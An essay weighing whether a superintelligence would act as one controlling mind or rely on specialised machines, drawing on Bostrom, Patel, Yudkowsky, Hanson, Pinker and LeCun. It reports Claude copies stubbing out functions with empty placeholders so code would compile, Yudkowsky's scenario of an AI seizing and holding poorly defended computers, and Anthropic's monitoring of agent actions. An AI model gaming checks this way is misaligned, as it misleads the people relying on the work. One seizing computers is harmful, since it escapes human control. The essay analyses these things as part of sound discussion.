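# Would a superintelligence run everything itself or rely on specialised machines?

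## Four claims inside one question

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or group of systems, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers disagree about how it would get ordinary work done. Some expect a single machine mind to run everything, down to the details, while others expect specialised machines, such as cleaning robots, to do most of the work, with or without a general mind behind them. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and part comes from treating several claims as one.

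A superintelligence could clean an office building every night in several ways. It might control a humanoid body that uses the same mop and bucket as a human cleaner. It might direct a purpose-built robot with brushes and a water tank, choosing every turn of the wheels itself. Or it might order a cleaning robot that runs itself, specify which floors it wants done by six in the morning, and leave the robot alone unless something breaks.

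The building ends up clean in all three cases, and in all three someone could say that "the superintelligence does the cleaning". That sentence can carry any of four claims:

- One system could do every job. This is a claim about ability.
- One system does every job, without specialised tools. This is a claim about production.
- One system decides the details of every job. This is a claim about control, and the usual word for such control is micromanagement, as opposed to setting a goal and leaving the details to whoever does the task.
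- There is only one such system. This is a claim about unity.

The claim about ability entails none of the other three, although people who accept it often assume that they follow. One short counterexample is enough to refute each inference.

In production, being able to do a task yourself does not show that doing so is the most efficient option. Many people can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper, but nearly all of them use a calculator. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to mop ten floors with a humanoid body and still buy a floor-scrubbing machine, if the machine does the job faster or with less electricity.

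On control, the law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household in 2030 whose AI agent offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The user taps "Yes", and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model, while a cluster of small, cheap models from a different developer probes the routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's, and nobody can establish which AI approved the routing. The story was invented to make a point about liability. Still, the agent in it left the router probing to other models, though it could presumably have done that work itself.

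Unity could fail even if a superintelligence could do every job, because two rival companies might each finish one in the same month. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a superintelligent machine stands alone at the top only if it is so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Whether a machine meets that condition depends as much on its rivals as on the machine itself.

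Production and control also come apart from each other, as the building shows once a fourth arrangement joins the three above.

| Who cleans the building | Specialised tool? | Does the centre decide the details? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid body, driven by the superintelligence | No | Yes |
| Purpose-built robot, directed motion by motion | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose-built robot that runs itself | Yes | No |
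| Humanoid with its own on-board controller | No | No |

So arguments about whether specialised robots will be common are little help in predicting whether one centre will steer everything, and vice versa.

### What the basic terms mean

General intelligence is the ability to do, or quickly learn, a very wide range of tasks, including new ones. According to the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book's definition already included learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

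Many later definitions compare AI with humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose ranking a system on each one against a broad sample of adults. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

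Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, doubt that any such measure yields a single ranking. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define general intelligence as roughly the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. Intelligence in this sense varies by degree along many dimensions, and they see no principled way to weight those dimensions into one score. They also point out that no finite entity could achieve every goal in every environment. If they are right, the claim about ability, taken literally, is false of every system. The more modest claim worth arguing about is that one system could do every job that people now do, at least as well as they do it. Even a very capable system might have odd gaps, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman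 performance with errors that few humans would make.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify systems as narrow or general, then grade their performance against skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality itself, from G.0 to G.5. It places the Go-playing program AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2 and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3, and reserves G.5 for a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

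The word "cognitive" leaves out physical work, which the building also needs. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, that Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it. A system could therefore qualify as AGI without being able to pick up a mop. To do every job, it would need both general intelligence and a body to act through, which might be a humanoid or a brush on wheels.

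Definitions of superintelligence also compare machines with humans, but require them to be far more capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good wrote of a machine in the singular, as many people have since. The definition at the start allows for a group of systems, so that using the term doesn't assume the claim about unity.

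A specialised, or narrow, system is a machine or model built or trained for one job or a small set of related jobs. A narrow system can still be very good at its job. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played better than people but could do nothing else. Ability in one narrow field also does not carry over to another. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example, a self-driving car cannot submit a legal chess move when someone holds a chessboard up to its cameras.

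The boundary between a system and its tools is less clear. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not separate cleanly. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the equipment around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. This approach may be sensible for testing, but it would not work for the question about production, because a superintelligence that owned ten thousand floor-scrubbing robots could count them all as parts of itself and so, by definition, use no tools. Classifying a tool by the job its makers built or trained it for, regardless of who owns it or what it is connected to, avoids this problem.

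An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions, though the term has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent compare OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI says agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes what the user can delegate. Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools, so its definition is about who decides the details, which is the question of control at a smaller scale.

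A copy is one of many running instances of the same trained model. Copies make "only one system" hard to interpret. The household in the law article has eighteen instances of one model at work, including the original, and Arbel and colleagues ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. Counting machines does not help, since even a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. Nor does counting models help much, because copies may share a goal or work at cross purposes. They suggest looking for stable units with a coherent set of goals. They would encourage such units to form by letting AIs run legal companies that own money and computing power, on the theory that an AI manager will share control of those assets only with AIs that have the same goals. Nobody has tried this, and the theory depends heavily on incentives working as they should.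 The criterion is still useful, because the numbers of trained models, running copies and agents with goals of their own can all differ.

### Whether a singleton must control the details

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be a machine; it could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It need not even have a headquarters. Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that if all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who hold them would together make up a singleton.

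Bostrom says a singleton need not control the details. It could contain a huge variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, it might act only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security, and those living under it might hardly notice it from day to day. It might also increase diversity on purpose, if that served its goals. He calls it a mistake to assume that a singleton must have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as the tendency to micro-manage. The *Singleton* entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong makes the same point.

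This settles a question of definition but leaves the forecast open. Bostrom grants that some possible singletons would have those vices, but does not estimate how many. The definition does require some control, since an agency that could not tax or allocate territory would not qualify. But a singleton need not control finer details, such as how the cleaning robot's wheels turn. So even a reader who shares Bostrom's opinion that Earth-originating life will more likely than not end up with a singleton has learned almost nothing about who, or what, will decide how to clean the building.

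### Three kinds of specialisation

"Specialised" is as ambiguous as "one", because a machine can be specialised in its body, its trained model, or its role among copies of the same model.

A machine has a specialised body when its hardware is built for a particular task, as with a car or a floor-cleaning robot. The model that controls the robot may be entirely general.

How specialised a trained model is depends on what it was trained on. AlphaGo learned from professional games of Go and from playing against itself, and it plays only Go. Developers can also narrow a general model. They can fine-tune it by training it further on data from one domain, or distil it by training a smaller model to reproduce its behaviour, often on a narrower range of tasks.

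Machines can specialise in different roles without differing in hardware or training. The copies in the household story start out identical, but some measure the connection while others consult an outside service, because they have different instructions and, before long, different memories. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentions a similar case in biology, where each cell of a human body stores the whole genome but expresses only a fraction of it.

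These differences matter first when plans change. A building manager who wants the brush robot to wash windows needs new hardware. A model trained only on floors needs more training. A copy of a general model may need only a new instruction.

A purpose-built body or a narrowly trained model makes the claim about production false. A division of roles among copies does not, because one trained model still does all the work without special equipment. Someone who predicts many "specialised AIs" may therefore be predicting copies of one model in different roles, which a believer in a single all-purpose mind could accept. Bodies and models can also be specialised independently. A general model can control the box with brushes, and a model trained only to clean can control a humanoid.

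### The four views

Four views compete over which of these claims would hold in practice.

One claim is that a single mind would run everything. Patel describes a company in which copies of one AI executive review every decision, though he is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right.

One claim is that specialised machines do the work and no general mind is needed. The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He holds that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and he expects the same to be true of intelligence.

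The engineer Eric Drexler holds that general ability comes from many separate services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates his position with the remark that nobody has a reason to write a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go.

One claim is that a general mind builds and uses specialised tools. The machine Good imagined in 1965 is a precursor of this view. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him as saying that it would be better than people at designing machines, among other things, although he had in mind machines with better minds, not better tools such as floor-scrubbers.

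## The case for one mind that runs everything

The most detailed argument for this view is *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which Patel developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including the chief executive's. He assumes that these AIs can do basically anything a person can do, and asks what follows from their being software. He thinks people who expect human-level AI pay too much attention to how clever each model will be, and overlook that whoever has one such worker can make a million copies of it.

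### A company staffed by copies

First-rate engineers are scarce today. Patel's examples are Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two well-known Google engineers. Once an AI has skills like theirs, a company can add another copy for only the cost of the computing power to run it. The company pays for the training once, however many copies it runs, so it can afford to train the AI far more deeply than it would train any employee. Spending $10 million to train one worker would be absurd, but the same sum spread over 10,000 copies of an AI comes to $1,000 each. A company could also copy a whole team that works well together and put the copies on a thousand projects at once.

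A single mind could run a whole company if the company made AI copies of its boss. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on reports that other people have filtered. An AI version of him could oversee as much as its chips allowed. Patel imagines copies of this "AI Sundar" replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, setting every product's strategy, checking every code change and answering every customer's message. Patel calls this micromanagement and considers it an advantage.

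Much of the usual case against micromanagement rests on the limits of human managers, because when a boss insists on approving everything, people soon have to wait for approval. If a company can buy more of the boss's attention whenever it needs some, they no longer have to wait.

But the copies would not stay identical. One that spent a month with hospital customers would know things the others did not. After a year the company would have 30,000 managers with different experience and perhaps different opinions, much like an ordinary company. So in Patel's scheme, the copies must send what they learn back to a central model, "mega-Sundar". It could read written summaries, exchange internal numerical representations with the copies instead of words, or have new knowledge written directly into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever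 again".

This is the weakest step. Patel describes what merging would achieve, but his evidence that it would work is mostly analogy. One example is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers, but steering is probably much easier to pool than a manager's judgement about which product to cancel. Another is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few words of a text and a large model checks them. This saves time because the large model can check several words at once faster than it can write them one by one. It is a good precedent for central review wherever checking takes less work than doing, but checking a business strategy may take about as much thought as devising one.

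Patel also expects staff to stop having aims of their own. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when someone hired to act for another person has different goals or knows things that person does not. Employees may care more about promotion than about the company's profits, for example. In Patel's essay this problem vanishes inside the firm, because every manager is the same executive. He concedes that it gets worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AIs in charge would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Even on his account, then, the single mind's goals might differ from its owners' goals.

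The central mind would also be expensive to run. Patel suggests it could make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing power for mega-Sundar, which could then simulate years of market competition before deciding whether to buy a rival. Using so expensive a mind to answer routine questions, such as those about lost passwords, would be wasteful. Patel's solution is to keep distilling the central model for particular jobs, and he says it "obviously" makes sense for the distilled copies to be highly specialised.

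He means specialisation in skills more than in facts. Llama-7B, a small language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), already stores more facts about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows. If a human-level model needs more than a trillion parameters, basic facts about everything would take up less than 1% of it, so there would be little reason to leave them out. Complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to take far more room. A plumbing model would therefore contain some facts about physics but lack a physicist's skills.

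A distilled plumbing model is a specialised model, so Patel's company is already a counterexample to the claim that one system does all the work without specialised tools. He barely discusses machinery. He imagines copies of an AI Elon Musk designing a car company's batteries and working as mechanics at its dealerships, but he does not describe the physical bodies the mechanics would use.

He argues for unity of control inside a firm, with one executive's judgement behind every decision, but doesn't extend this to the whole economy. He thinks firms would probably grow much larger, but not that one would inevitably absorb the rest, because a planner needs some outside measure of success, such as profit and loss. He has 25% confidence in the whole picture, but could still consider each part likely, since several things have to go right together. For example, three independent steps with a 63%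 chance each would give the same figure.

### One project far ahead of the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which would be a reason to expect a single winner. He and Robin Hanson debated this process, which they nicknamed "foom", on their blogs in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

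Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson doubted that any small team, including an AI project, could do this. Yudkowsky thought AI was different because it could improve its own intelligence.

Better general reasoning helps in every field where reasoning is useful, including chip design, finance and the design of AI, whereas a better lawnmower only helps with lawns. An AI that got better at reasoning would therefore get better at making its successor, which would be better still at making the one after that. Yudkowsky's main precedent is the human brain. Humans used the same brain to farm and to build rockets, without evolving a separate organ for each, and it let them overtake every other species.

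In his comments on the early posts, Yudkowsky says the factors he considers most important include cumulative advantage, where earlier wins make later wins more likely, and what he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thinks these explain why human brains took over the world while Douglas Engelbart, who pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s, did not. Engelbart's team built better tools for thinking, but their brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky also mentions exclusivity. Rivals can normally copy a good design, but an AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet might then defend them against other AIs.

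How far the leader pulls ahead depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose two projects start from the same level a month apart. If each doubles its ability every year, the leader is always about 6% ahead, because 2^(1/12) is about 1.06. Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, shortly before the end of its second year, the follower is still on its fifth. The leader is then more than forty times as capable, without having sabotaged anyone or stolen any computers. Nothing real could follow this curve for long, since it reaches infinity at 24 months. The case for a single dominant project therefore depends on whether AI development could stay close to the curve for long enough to leave everyone else behind.

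There is now some evidence about the feedback itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. Outsiders cannot fully check the work because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

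The early part of Yudkowsky's curve would look like this, but so would a one-off speed-up from a useful new tool, and a single comparison over a year or so isn't enough to distinguish them. METR's figure compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't measure the company's lead over other labs. If rival labs get a similar boost from their own models, the gap between them and Anthropic need not widen.

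Even a very good reasoner has to wait for some evidence. Anthropic pointed out, in a paper covered by The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that a self-improving AI could not learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting for those decades to pass. So an improvement in reasoning might in principle spread to every field and still reach medicine much later than software. This weakens the argument for sudden dominance of the whole economy more than it weakens the argument for a runaway lead in AI research.

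If Yudkowsky is right about all of it, he has shown that there may be one winner, which is the claim about unity. He hasn't shown that the winner would make everyone's decisions, and he didn't think he had. In the same comments, he tells Hanson that a mind more powerful than any other could still not go around "killing people or telling them what to do". Whether it did would depend on its goals. His argument also doesn't support the claim that the winner would work without tools. UberTool could dominate other industries because its costs were low, and a company that cares about costs has every reason to buy the floor-scrubber.

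Anyone arguing that a single mind would run everything therefore has to combine the two arguments. Yudkowsky's winner would have to organise the entire economy the way Patel's AI executive organises Google. Patel doubts this would happen, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require it.

### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

Patel was writing about future AIs that match people at nearly everything, but by 2026 a programmer could try a small version of his copying step. Jarred Sumner describes doing so in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner created Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. He had written it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors before the program runs. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files.

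Over 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 "workflows", loops that handed out tasks to copies of one model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once, typically in groups of four. One copy wrote the code, two looked for faults in it, and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. None of the copies had special training for its role, and they differed only in their instructions and the information they were given.

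The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on all six platforms. Sumner estimates that the computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and that the job would otherwise have taken three engineers one year. That is $55,000 for each year of engineering work replaced, not counting Sumner's own time. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, which his team has since fixed.

Sumner is not a neutral source, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But part of his account has outside support. He wrote that Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, already ran on the new version of Bun, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

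So for this job, skill cost roughly what the computing cost. But the job was unusually suitable, because it had two advantages that most managers lack. The old program showed what each new file had to do, and a test suite with about a million checks could detect errors in the result.

The copies did not coordinate as smoothly as Patel's would. About two minutes into the full run, one copy issued a command that sets aside unsaved changes, another issued the command that brings them back, and a command that throws them away followed. The copies shared a folder, so they were undoing each other's work. Sumner had to ban those commands and split the copies among four separate folders. Later, when told to get all the code to compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which let the code compile but did nothing useful. Sumner dealt with this by adding a rule for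 the reviewers.

The placeholders are a small principal-agent problem, since the worker followed the wording of the order but defeated its purpose. Sumner also found that a copy that had written some code was inclined to get it accepted, as a human author would be, so he had other copies review it. Sharing the same weights did not give the copies the same aims in practice. Patel could reply that these were 2026 models passing text and code to each other, whereas his would share their internal representations directly. That's fair, but Sumner got good work by having copies challenge each other, whereas Patel expects it to come from their agreement.

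It is hard to say who was in charge. Sumner made the large decisions, such as rewriting everything at once and staying close to the original design. He spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, then watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. When he saw a recurring fault, he usually had Claude change the instructions and let the copies redo the work. He also read much of the code before merging it. But no central mind chose the details of a million new lines. The closest thing to Patel's all-seeing executive was the rule that two reviewers examine every change, and those reviewers were ordinary copies that had a narrow assignment and couldn't see the whole project.

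The copies also relied on specialised tools throughout. At one stage the Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, and a workflow divided the list among the 64 copies. Claude could presumably have looked for those errors by reading the code, but using the compiler made more sense.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic's own operations are much larger. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic released the count alongside *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September. This happens to be the number of Google managers whom Patel replaces with copies of AI Sundar.

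People still direct these agents, however, and the agents are not managers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, on Anthropic's scale, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervises. For more than 90% of the work, AI at least does large portions under close human direction. Claude does none of the work with full autonomy. These percentages are less certain than the count of agents, since Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the field has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI's work has its own risks.

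The number of agents is weak evidence of whether they are centrally directed. Thirty thousand agents could all be working on one plan or handling thousands of unrelated requests from different employees.

Anthropic uses an automatic monitor to check every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the monitor covered more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks. Roughly 50 of those transcripts reach a human.

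No human executive could look at a billion decisions a month, so Patel seems to be right that software can remove the limit on a manager's attention. But the monitor's task is far easier than AI Sundar's would be. It has to recognise dangerous commands, which doesn't require working out which experiment is most worth running next, so it is more like Bostrom's enforcer of background conditions. A better test of Patel's forecast would be how many of the 30,000 agents take their orders from another copy of Claude instead of a person, which can't be determined from the headcount.

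## The case for specialised machines without a general mind

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Patel and Yudkowsky start from a confused idea when they both assume a machine with general intelligence and ask what would follow. He thinks nobody has explained what general intelligence would consist of, so he expects better machines for particular jobs and no all-purpose mind. Robin Hanson makes a similar forecast from the history of technology, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that even humans are specialists.

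### Better gadgets

Pinker makes his argument in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange on Scott Aaronson's blog about how far language models could go as they got larger. Aaronson, a computer scientist, was then about to spend a year at OpenAI.

Pinker defines intelligence as roughly the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, whether a basketball tactic is clever depends on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it is playing under professional or college rules. Somebody has to build the goal into a machine, and no machine can have information about every law of its environment. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets".

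Engineers should therefore build the best machine they can for each job, such as driving, translating or emptying a dishwasher. Pinker sees no reason to care whether the best driving machine would also be a good baby-sitter. Copying the human mind seems to him as odd a goal as building a machine with all the frailties of the human body.

Pinker's definition of intelligence doesn't rule out a general machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from nearly the same definition and call a system more general if it can handle more kinds of goal and environment. A person who drives well and is good with babies has two of Pinker's intelligences. To rule out a machine that combines them, Pinker would also have to claim either that skill at one goal is little help with others or that nobody would pay for the combination.

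The first of these has not held up well. Pinker wrote in 2022 that nobody used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to answer email or draft legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. He thought this was because its designers had built it to continue text. People now use its successors for both jobs, although those models are still first trained to continue text.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. The real Einstein took until 1915, and eleven years divided by a thousand is about four days. If sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker were added, each able to work with thousands of copies, Aaronson thinks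 they would soon be the main intellectual force on earth. He doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way, but wanted a case that is possible in principle and that almost anyone would call superintelligent.

Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein said that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker doubted that giving such advice in seconds would make a machine superintelligent. He also doubted that speed would help much with science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If that number doubles with each added element, a search that runs a thousand times faster can only handle theories with about ten more elements in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024.

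Aaronson objected that his simulated Einstein would not search blindly, because it would have whatever talent the real one had for skipping bad theories and would also think faster. He seems right. But his objection doesn't address Pinker's other point about speed, that faster scientists would still have to wait for their experiments. Anthropic's point about the long-term effects of drugs is similar.

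To get from a brilliant physicist to something that outdoes humanity in general, Aaronson has to add a mathematician and a novelist. The result is a society of specialists running on computers. If such a society is possible, so is superhuman ability across many fields, but that ability need not belong to a single mind.

The two men resumed a month later, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker now compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Machines can fly and see X-rays, but each ability depends on its own technology, and no engineer makes progress by studying "superpower". He also recalled the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners predicted in the 1960s, which may be physically possible but would be very hard to build and hardly worth having. Driving has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in its output, yet years of heavy investment had not solved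 it. A machine that surpassed humans at everything would have to overcome many such difficulties.

Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for playing music, talking to friends, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing hard calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would combine such different abilities, and warns that even one of them would be extremely difficult to build. This would have been sound advice to engineers with a century of work ahead of them, but wrong as an argument that the general-purpose computer could never exist.

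The computer is a good answer to Pinker, though it doesn't support only Aaronson's side. One device does all those things, but it runs separate programs for music and the calendar, each written for its purpose. A Victorian who predicted one machine for everything would have been right about the hardware, but the software is still a set of specialised tools.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson argued in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. A floor-scrubbing robot, for example, needs brushes that don't tangle and wheels that grip wet tiles, and nobody is likely to derive these from a theory of intelligence. In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson pointed out that Douglas Engelbart had a head start in computing but lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and saw his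 team disperse. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved Engelbart.

Hanson made the point more generally in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. If you listed everything a company knows how to do and the value of each item, a few items would be useful almost everywhere and many would be useful in only one place. Hanson holds that most of the total value would lie in those specific items. He argues that improvements follow the same pattern, so progress comes mostly in small steps. For instance, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800.

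Suppose a company's one general tool is worth $10 million a year, and its thousand specific tools are worth $100,000 each, or $100 million together. Making the general tool 50% better would add $5 million a year, and so would making all the specific tools 5% better. But improving the general tool is worth more if it can then improve the others. Yudkowsky believes reasoning is such a tool, and much of his disagreement with Hanson is about whether it is.

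Hanson suspects people expect intelligence to be simple because they picture von Neumann and assume he was better than everyone else in about five ways, when it may have been 100,000. He also thinks the human brain has much the same architecture as a chimpanzee's, and that modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking took our ancestors past a threshold after which culture could accumulate. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) similarly describes intelligence as a bundle of "idiot savants", each gifted in one domain, such as spatial relations. As the bundle grows, the area that none of them can handle shrinks but never disappears.

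These accounts of what general ability is made of leave room for a general mind. Hanson thinks human brains are smart because they contain many modules, none of them fully general, and use a lot of them for each task. A person with such a brain can still learn to be a plumber or a surgeon. If AI works the same way, a general machine would be slow to build and would probably need contributions from many companies, but it could still exist.

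Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted DeepMind's October 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, as evidence against Hanson. The previous version used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used only one. It learned without any human games or the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries, and played better as a result. Running on four of Google's own AI chips, it reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. A single laboratory built it, without a market of outside suppliers providing specialised parts.

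Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that one more was welcome but proved little. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and he expected that a machine able to do most of the work in an economy would have to be far more complex than a Go program.

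Both men had a point. DeepMind's method was general and contained very little about Go beyond the rules, but the program it produced could not play chess. The episode fits Hanson's forecast of many narrow machines better than it fits his reason for the forecast. He thought each machine would require thousands of hard-won insights, but DeepMind's program took three days to train.

Another common objection is that a general system doesn't need one design that is best at every task, because it can run a different program for each, as a laptop does. This is a good answer to the argument that no machine could both play chess and trade stocks because a chess program trades stocks poorly, though Hanson's argument is subtler than that. But the programs on a laptop are specialised tools. The objection therefore supports the claim that one system could do every job, but it also implies that the system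 would use specialised tools.

In 2019 Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He distrusted researchers' guesses about AI as a whole, and preferred to ask them how far their own specialities had come in twenty years. His estimate is now out of date. He had said that past experience would stop being a guide if the conditions of research changed, and they soon changed. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and six years later Sumner's copies of Claude rewrote Bun. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still said in January 2026 that AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). But his co-founder Shane Legg had suggested a month earlier that a "minimal AGI" might arrive as early as 2028, about ninety years before Hanson's earliest date.

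Language models are also a problem for Hanson's wider argument. He expected most of the value to lie in specific tools, but these models are general tools that learned to translate, program and draft contracts from broadly the same training, without a separate industry supplying each skill. He could still be right that progress comes in small steps, since many small improvements in data, chips and training methods went into these models.

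### Folding proteins and folding laundry

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told a podcast in late 2025 that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He thinks people are specialised and only feel general, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He and three colleagues, including Goldfeder and Wyder, made the full case in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

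Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. They argue that people call him good at chess only because other people are so much worse. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to us but is hard for machines, because our ability to walk evolved over a very long time, while we never evolved to play chess. Human abilities cluster around what our ancestors needed, and we overlook the abilities outside that cluster because we don't have them.

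Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised AI systems do better than general ones when resources are limited, since energy spent on learning one task is not available for another. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method is best for every possible problem. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did so well because it was designed and trained for that purpose. They therefore conclude that the same AI should not be used both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry.

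Proponents of specialised machines accept that a single system might keep up with the specialists if it was specialised on the inside, for instance by sending protein problems to one part of its network and laundry tasks to another. Some large models already route their inputs this way. In that case, it hardly matters whether the protein-folder and the laundry-folder are two products or two parts of one. Their physical requirements differ more than their software does, since a laundry robot needs arms and AlphaFold doesn't.

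They propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The system would not need any of these skills at the outset, and they would measure its intelligence by how fast it learned new ones. A cleaning robot, for example, would be judged by how long it took to become better than a human cleaner in a building it had never seen.

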